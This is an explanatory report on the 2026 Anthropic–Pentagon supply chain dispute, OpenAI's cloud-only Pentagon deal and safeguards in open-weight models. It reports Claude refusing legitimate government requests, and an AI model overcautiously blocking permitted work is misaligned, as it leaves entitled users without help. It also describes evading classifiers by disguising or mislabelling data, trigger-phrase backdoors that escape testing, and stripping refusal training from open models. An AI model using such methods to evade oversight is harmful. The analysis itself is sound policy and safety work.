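American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

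For a while the Department seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

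Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Department's complaint that a supplier was making policy is stronger on surveillance, because a developer is well placed to judge its own model's reliability but has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

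On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's reported "safety layer" was "safety theater".

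In March the Department formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### What happens to a model after delivery

Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Department or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Department then test the model with prompts that resemble the work they want it for, and compare its answers with those of other models and humans. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback. The Department deploys the model only after approving it.

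From then on the model is static, and Anthropic has no access to its weights. Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing.

Claude Gov lacks the commercial service's classifiers and has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect what the model does. Lin calls the usage policy for this work a "purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

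Anthropic made the same argument to the appeals court in April. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported that Anthropic said it loses access to Claude once the Department deploys it. This was an awkward argument for a company known for its concern with safety, because it meant telling a court that it had almost no control over one of its most sensitive deployments.

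### The five means of enforcement

Anthropic can't see how the Department uses Claude, so it can learn about that use only from people. An Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation did a lot of damage. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Department took the comment as a supplier questioning its operations. The record before Lin doesn't show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, doubted that Claude could do the job, or meant something else. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody has described any attempt to stop the operation.

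Anthropic can't block a particular use either. The monitor can't withhold an answer, so any refusal has to come from the model. Anthropic trains the model to refuse before delivering it and can't adjust that behavior afterwards.

Anthropic depends on the Department to update Claude Gov. If Anthropic discovered a new way around the model's safeguards, it would have to train another model and offer it to the Department, which could keep running the old one for as long as it liked.

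Anthropic also can't withdraw a model it has already delivered. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic doesn't seem to have wanted the military to stop, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. But even if Anthropic had wanted to cut off access, it had no way to do so. Its remaining power is to refuse to supply the next model. That power matters more for AI than for most products because models go out of date so quickly, but it works slowly, and the government might take it away under the Defense Production Act.

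Anthropic also has to take the Department's word that the delivered weights are still in place and that the monitor is on. Lin's order describes no attestation or other check that Anthropic could run. The Department, as the customer, inspects the model, and its concern was that Anthropic might tamper with it.

Anthropic's remaining safeguards are its contract with the Department and the model's training. Any evidence that the Department had broken the contract would be on a classified network that Anthropic can't read.

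### What the Department feared

The Department's case against Anthropic began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. He claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in).

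During the litigation, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic would disable Claude. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government told Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

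The memo's concern about drift turned out to be a misunderstanding, because new data can't degrade a static model. New data could affect a replacement model, but the Department would test that model before using it.

Hidden behavior is a harder problem. The government eventually settled on the argument that Anthropic might deliver a future model it had already "poisoned". Lin answered that the Department tests every model, decides when to deploy it, and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a poisoned one. The Department had also audited the Anthropic technology it already used and didn't claim to have found anything malicious. Lin also pointed out that many defense software suppliers could try to slip something unwanted into an update.

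This is a good legal answer, since the government had to support its claim, but it is weaker as a technical one. Tests show only how a model responds to the prompts that testers think of, and a malicious developer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase. People can't read a model's weights the way they read program code. At the hearing in Washington, two of the three appeals judges raised the concern that Claude is opaque. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said that AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Evidence about today's Claude therefore couldn't settle much for him.

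But excluding Anthropic doesn't solve this problem, because the Department has it with every model it buys. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Yet Anthropic argues about its restrictions in public, so the company seems unlikely to hide them.

The Department's behavior also fits badly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

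### Refused prompts and a phone call

The Department had better evidence that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) adds that the appeals court record describes Claude refusing government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

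As described, none of this was mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare. Claude's training had presumably made it cautious about subjects that are dangerous in most people's hands but routine for a government agency. This supports the Department's case more than anything in Michael's memo does, because a developer can write a contract that prohibits exactly two uses but can't train a model to refuse only those two.

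The CDC case is still weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. Anthropic's head of public sector declared that, outside the negotiations, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. He had an interest in saying so, but the government didn't contradict him.

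Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the proposal as an offer to relax that policy. Both descriptions could be honest. Anthropic may have thought it was being more generous by allowing exceptions to a ban, while an officer with minutes to act would see an executive in San Francisco deciding whether the operation could go ahead.

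Such a call would have achieved less than either side implied. Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, so its permission would have changed only what the contract allowed. If training had made Claude refuse the task, it would probably have kept refusing. Otherwise, the Department could have gone ahead without calling, and Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out.

### Two courts and two statutes

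| | Judge Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
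| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | Designation and the wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Department's systems and contracts stands |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, which doesn't cover a company openly refusing a contract term. She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond first. She reasoned in part that the measures went far beyond what the stated risk could justify. The Department could have stopped buying Claude instead, and she left it free to do so.

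Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control" over lawful military uses. According to Lin's findings, though, Anthropic had reserved very little control, since it had a promise from the Department but no way to enforce it.

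The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the court ruled two to one for the Department. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

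Both courts agreed that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode. But the majority held that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive.

The courts are harder to reconcile on why the Department acted. The majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin pointed to a filing that suggests otherwise. In it, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract permitted, so signing wouldn't have removed the supposed risk. Some of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin was also considering Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors,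 which the two men had announced in abusive social media posts.

### Training as manipulation

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something underhand because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but RedState quotes him as calling the manipulation a "certainty", since Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests.

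The statute also covers manipulation that would "deny" the use of a product. The majority thought this could include withholding some of Claude's abilities from the government, according to 24tv.ua's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian summary of Ars Technica's reporting.

The practical worry was that Claude might refuse to act when a weapon or defense system depended on it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical system might "fail to engage". This is a reasonable worry for a military, since a failure during an attack does the same harm whatever the supplier intended.

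Katsas and Lin can both be right if they mean different times, though Katsas's sentence appears to flatly contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic can't enforce the policy by technical means. Anthropic can train refusals into a model before delivery but can't add or remove any afterward.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the two prohibited uses. Lin finds only that "some" of commercial Claude's layers of protection also exist on Claude Gov, which doesn't establish what Claude Gov would do if asked to choose a target. The Department could find out by testing, and perhaps it has. If Claude Gov complied, the majority's worry about the two limits would apply only to future models.

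The answer also affects what the Pentagon was asking for. If the limits were only in written terms, Anthropic could have met the demand by signing new ones. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, relies on the same factual premise as the majority, that the restrictions are in the weights. Özden argues that Anthropic would therefore have had to create new models to do the two things, and compares this to *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't force a web designer to make sites for same-sex weddings.

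Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law far beyond its purpose. Congress, she wrote, wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

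The statute's wording gives the majority some support, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and people often manipulate things without malice. But under the majority's reading, almost any leading model that the Department buys could count as manipulated, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The statute still requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. Hegseth made those findings and the majority accepted them, even though the Department could have stopped buying Claude in the ordinary way.

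On closed networks, Claude Gov has no blocking classifiers, and Anthropic can't access its logs or turn it off. Trained-in refusals are the only technical safeguard left, and the majority treated them as the reason for excluding Anthropic. A developer that wants to avoid exclusion could train fewer refusals into its military models and put the limits in the contract instead. The Department would then have a more predictable tool, but the limits would depend entirely on the Department keeping its word.

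A developer could also tell the customer exactly what the model will refuse and have the customer agree to it before delivery. This seems the most sensible course, and it would address much of the legitimate worry about surprises in the field. But the Department had accepted the two prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy and worked under them for months before changing its mind, and the ruling gives a developer little protection when a customer does that.

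### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control" and so turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

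The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad enough importance for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the breadth of the majority's reading makes a rehearing plausible. No decision on the request had appeared by early December 2026.

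Until the court acts, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Other federal agencies can still use it, and contractors can use it for other customers.

Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibit weapons development and "battlefield management applications". This conflicts with the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop all restrictions except the two prohibitions, and RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits. Asked whether the Pentagon now uses Claude at all, Michael said it does not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, so some copies may still be running.

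## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day, OpenAI announced a design that should give it far more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The models would run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" (the classifiers and other controls around a model) that OpenAI would run and update itself. OpenAI would supply no models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on drones. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the military.

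On paper, the cloud-only agreement lets OpenAI keep most of the powers that Anthropic lost when it delivered its models, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from OpenAI.

### The red lines and the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit scores.

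The contract language in the same post is looser. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic refused. OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the clause mostly repeats existing restrictions.

The surveillance clause at first covered only "private information", which, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, left out personal data bought from brokers. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on March 2 to new wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking with purchased data. According to OpenAI, the Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. Nobody had formally signed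 the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

Critics objected to the agreement's wording. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, worried more about the word "surveillance". In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Carson argues that surveillance law uses the word for intercepting communications, so a determined Pentagon lawyer could say that searching purchased location records isn't surveillance. He also thought the new wording went further than current law, provided both sides acted in good faith.

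### What a classifier can see

OpenAI wrote that its design would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier can detect a violation only if the evidence is in the text it reads.

One of Carson's examples is a query for people in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on March 2. A classifier could easily identify this as a search of location records, but not whether the analyst was tracing a foreign agent or listing the people at a protest, or whether the records came from a court order or a data broker. If the analyst replaced the street names with codes, the classifier might not even be able to detect that the phones were in America.

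Dario Amodei made this argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model has no information about whether a human is in the loop or whether the data it analyzes belongs to Americans, and that getting around its refusals can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data". He guessed that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and he soon apologized for the memo (Fortune, 2026). His percentages mean little, but his point about missing context doesn't depend on his motives.

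Mass surveillance is easier for OpenAI to detect because it takes many requests. A monitoring system that misses most of them could still detect that somebody is searching the records of a million people. But someone has to keep the logs and look for patterns across users, and most of the work has to go through the model. An agency could instead use a single request to get a program that scores everyone in a database, then run that program without the model.

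OpenAI would also have to be allowed to block the request. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards may block a request that is lawful but crosses a red line. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task the model had refused. If the contract says this, it is the most valuable term in the deal, so it is odd that OpenAI published the clauses about existing law but not this one.

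### Who reads the alerts

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whose cloud the models run on or who administers the machines. Only people with the right clearance and an account can open logs on a classified network, which rules out the company's ordinary investigators. OpenAI says its cleared researchers will be "in the loop", but not whether they receive the classifiers' alerts, whether they may read the prompts behind them, or whom they may tell. An engineer could discover a violation and be legally barred from describing it to the executive who has to decide whether to confront the Pentagon, if that executive has no clearance.

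The safeguards were unfinished when OpenAI announced them. Days later, OpenAI's national security policy lead said the terms "are still being negotiated", and The Decoder reported a three-month implementation period to settle the technical mechanisms. In a May 12 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) still wrote that it "will incorporate technical guardrails". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product on August 31 after months of security testing, but that product is for unclassified work.

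In July OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships, which apply to the Pentagon contract. In them, OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive environments "our visibility may appropriately be limited", and calls for audit logs and misuse classifiers "where the risk warrants". This may be realistic, but it is a considerable retreat from independent verification.

The only remedy OpenAI's announcement mentions for a violation is ending the contract, which is an awkward threat to use. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a supplier can rarely cancel a contract because the government broke its terms, although prototype agreements sometimes give suppliers more freedom to do so. The Pentagon had also just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a contract dispute. The letter to Amnesty says OpenAI "will work with the Department to remediate" noncompliant activity, and the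 July principles add that it may narrow or suspend a partnership.

Smaller technical sanctions would be more useful. If OpenAI really operates the safety stack, it could tighten a classifier, cut off one group of users or hold back the next model. It is unclear whether the Department would tolerate this. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* quotes Altman telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that at the same meeting he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That gives OpenAI some leverage as long as its models are clearly better than its rivals'.

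OpenAI also claimed that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz disputed this in March. Relying partly on private sources, he wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Judge Lin's findings in August contradicted him on both points, so OpenAI's comparison now looks fairer than it did. But the episode is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's side of the comparison, because a well-informed outsider got a classified deployment badly wrong, and it took sworn declarations in a lawsuit to correct the error.

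### Autonomous weapons and the cloud

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment". This is right for some weapons. A drone needs a model on board to keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link, and a missile interceptor may have no time to wait for a distant data center. The largest language models are also too big for a small drone's computer. The military uses other software for this work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software on Nvidia chips. So OpenAI probably withheld little that the Pentagon wanted from it by refusing edge deployment.

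But a weapon doesn't have to carry the model that controls it. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot flies a drone from a distant base. Planning is even better suited to the cloud. A model in a data center could study intelligence reports, choose and rank targets, and match each one to an aircraft, and the weapon would only need coordinates. The model would be in the cloud whether an officer checked every target carefully, approved hundreds in a few minutes, or set up the software so that nobody checked.

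US Central Command has already used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic considered the cloud-only promise irrelevant because such a system would run in the cloud anyway.

That leaves the contract's wording to keep a human in control. The contract relies on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Amodei objected that Hegseth can rewrite the directive at any time. OpenAI answers that its contract cites the version of January 25, 2023, so later changes don't matter. The guest post questions this, because the clause permitting "all lawful purposes" has no date. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be right about the weapons directive but wrong about the surveillance laws. The dispute is about how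 the contract's clauses fit together, and most of them are secret.

OpenAI's July principles make the red line harder to interpret. They say that "targeting-related uses are therefore not categorically disallowed" and that a human needn't approve every action if humans have set the type of target, the area and the time limit. Many people would call a weapon that picks its own targets within such limits autonomous. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published the same day, repeats that the company's contract allows no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The two statements are consistent only if "autonomous" means "without appropriate human judgment", which would make the red line much narrower than it sounds.

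### The lawsuit for the contracts

The Intercept sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, plus later amendments. OpenAI's February 27 amendment is the only released contract for classified networks. It confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and may go to "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who sees what. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but they don't include the companies' classified agreements, which could have one.

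The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that an earlier amendment describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft and OpenAI rejected it. The document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. In the February 27 version, the section under the same heading is blacked out.

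An agency can send out the wrong file by mistake, and both parties now deny that the phrase is in force. Even by their account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. OpenAI might also train such a model without a clause requiring it.

| What OpenAI says | Support from anyone else |
|---|---|
| Its cleared engineers work with the military | The released contract confirms it |
| The models run only in the cloud | OpenAI's word only |
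| OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers | OpenAI's word only; the oversight section is blacked out |
| OpenAI has full discretion over its safeguards | OpenAI's word only; the Pentagon at one point asked for few refusals |
| The contract has stronger surveillance wording | Axios' sources said both sides had agreed to it |
| Intelligence agencies may not use the models | OpenAI's word only; Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe it |

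### Google and the other suppliers

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google seems to have accepted weaker ones. In late April it extended its contract to classified networks, and the agreement requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government’s request", according to 9to5Google. It also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Both quotations come from a report in The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "full discretion" OpenAI says it has.

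Commercial filters would block plenty of legitimate military work, so any sensible supplier would adjust them. The important question is who decides when the supplier and the customer disagree, and Google appears to have left that to the customer. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described it the same way and called it "shameful", according to Fortune (2026). More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive.

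Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It can still decline projects. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Declining a project gives Google less precise control than running a filter, but Google can do it without seeing classified prompts.

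The Pentagon has also made classified agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the startup Reflection, according to Roth (2026). It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon can have these suppliers' filters adjusted. Microsoft and Amazon host other developers' models as well as their own, and it is unclear whether a developer's restrictions would follow its model onto their classified services. Altman warned employees early on that xAI, a competitor, might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*.

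The Pentagon could also use some OpenAI models without the company's cooperation. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, so the Pentagon could copy them to a closed network and run them without an agreement or OpenAI's classifiers and engineers. OpenAI would probably never find out. These models are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the military has good reason to keep paying for the better product. But sorting millions of purchased records or intercepted messages is mostly simple, repetitive work, and an older model may do it well enough.

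## Safeguards in open-weight models after release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, in two sizes of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger one at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The paper contrasts gpt-oss with an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. Because OpenAI runs GPT-4o itself, it was able to go back to the previous version, which it could not have done for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

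All five means of enforcement stop working once someone downloads the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes this loss as permanent. OpenAI's remaining influence comes from decisions it made before release: which requests it trained the model to refuse, what it kept the model from learning, and what the licence permits.

### How long the refusals last

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers, tested how well models' safeguards resist removal. The newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with free software and no specialist hardware, according to its report as carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a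 question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

This test is better evidence that the models complied than that their answers would have worked. Alice also has a commercial interest in the problem. But Google didn't dispute the finding and called such removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those are his own figures, and one person can download many times. However, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also reports growth in Hugging Face's listings, from about 600 models altered by one popular technique in 2024 to over 6,000.

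The creator also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so Google's refusal training gave very little protection against someone who already had the tool. The training is still useful to a school or shop that builds a chatbot on Gemma and wants it to refuse harmful requests.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous capability becomes available when a model no longer refuses harmful requests. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions on related science. Multiplying the two gives a rough score for how much dangerous help a malicious user could get from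 the model.

With safeguards in place, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy. On the biology questions, accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, the smallest would score about 0.52 at 95% compliance and the largest about 0.81. With safeguards intact and 5% compliance, the largest would score about 0.04.

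Larger models have more knowledge behind their refusals, so removing the refusals changes what they will answer more than it does for smaller models. A developer that tests only the version it plans to release would see little difference between a model with some knowledge of biology and one with a great deal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which Dombrowski and colleagues tested, was an exception. It complied much more often than the other Llama models even before anyone altered it.

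These scores are a crude measure of danger. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and someone who can pass a biology quiz may still be far from able to make a weapon. The two model families are also old now. The main result is easier to trust because it has a simple explanation, which is that training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove what it has learned.

Users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests and not notice.

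### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI assumed from the start that somebody would remove gpt-oss's refusals. Before release, it made malicious versions of the larger gpt-oss model, measured how dangerous they were, and never published them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss.

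OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for testing the model. The first was whether an attacker could bring it up to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create known biological threats.

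OpenAI answered no to both questions. It could bring refusals close to zero without making the model less capable, and further training in biology improved the model's scores considerably. But the malicious version was still slightly worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two models were about level on outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The malicious version was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

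Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. Every version scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

The comparison with other open models was less direct because OpenAI did not give those models malicious training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release. The reasoning behind the comparison is more worrying, because if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in risk can take open models past any threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also looking at absolute risk.

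OpenAI invited outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR, to criticise the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not what scores would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

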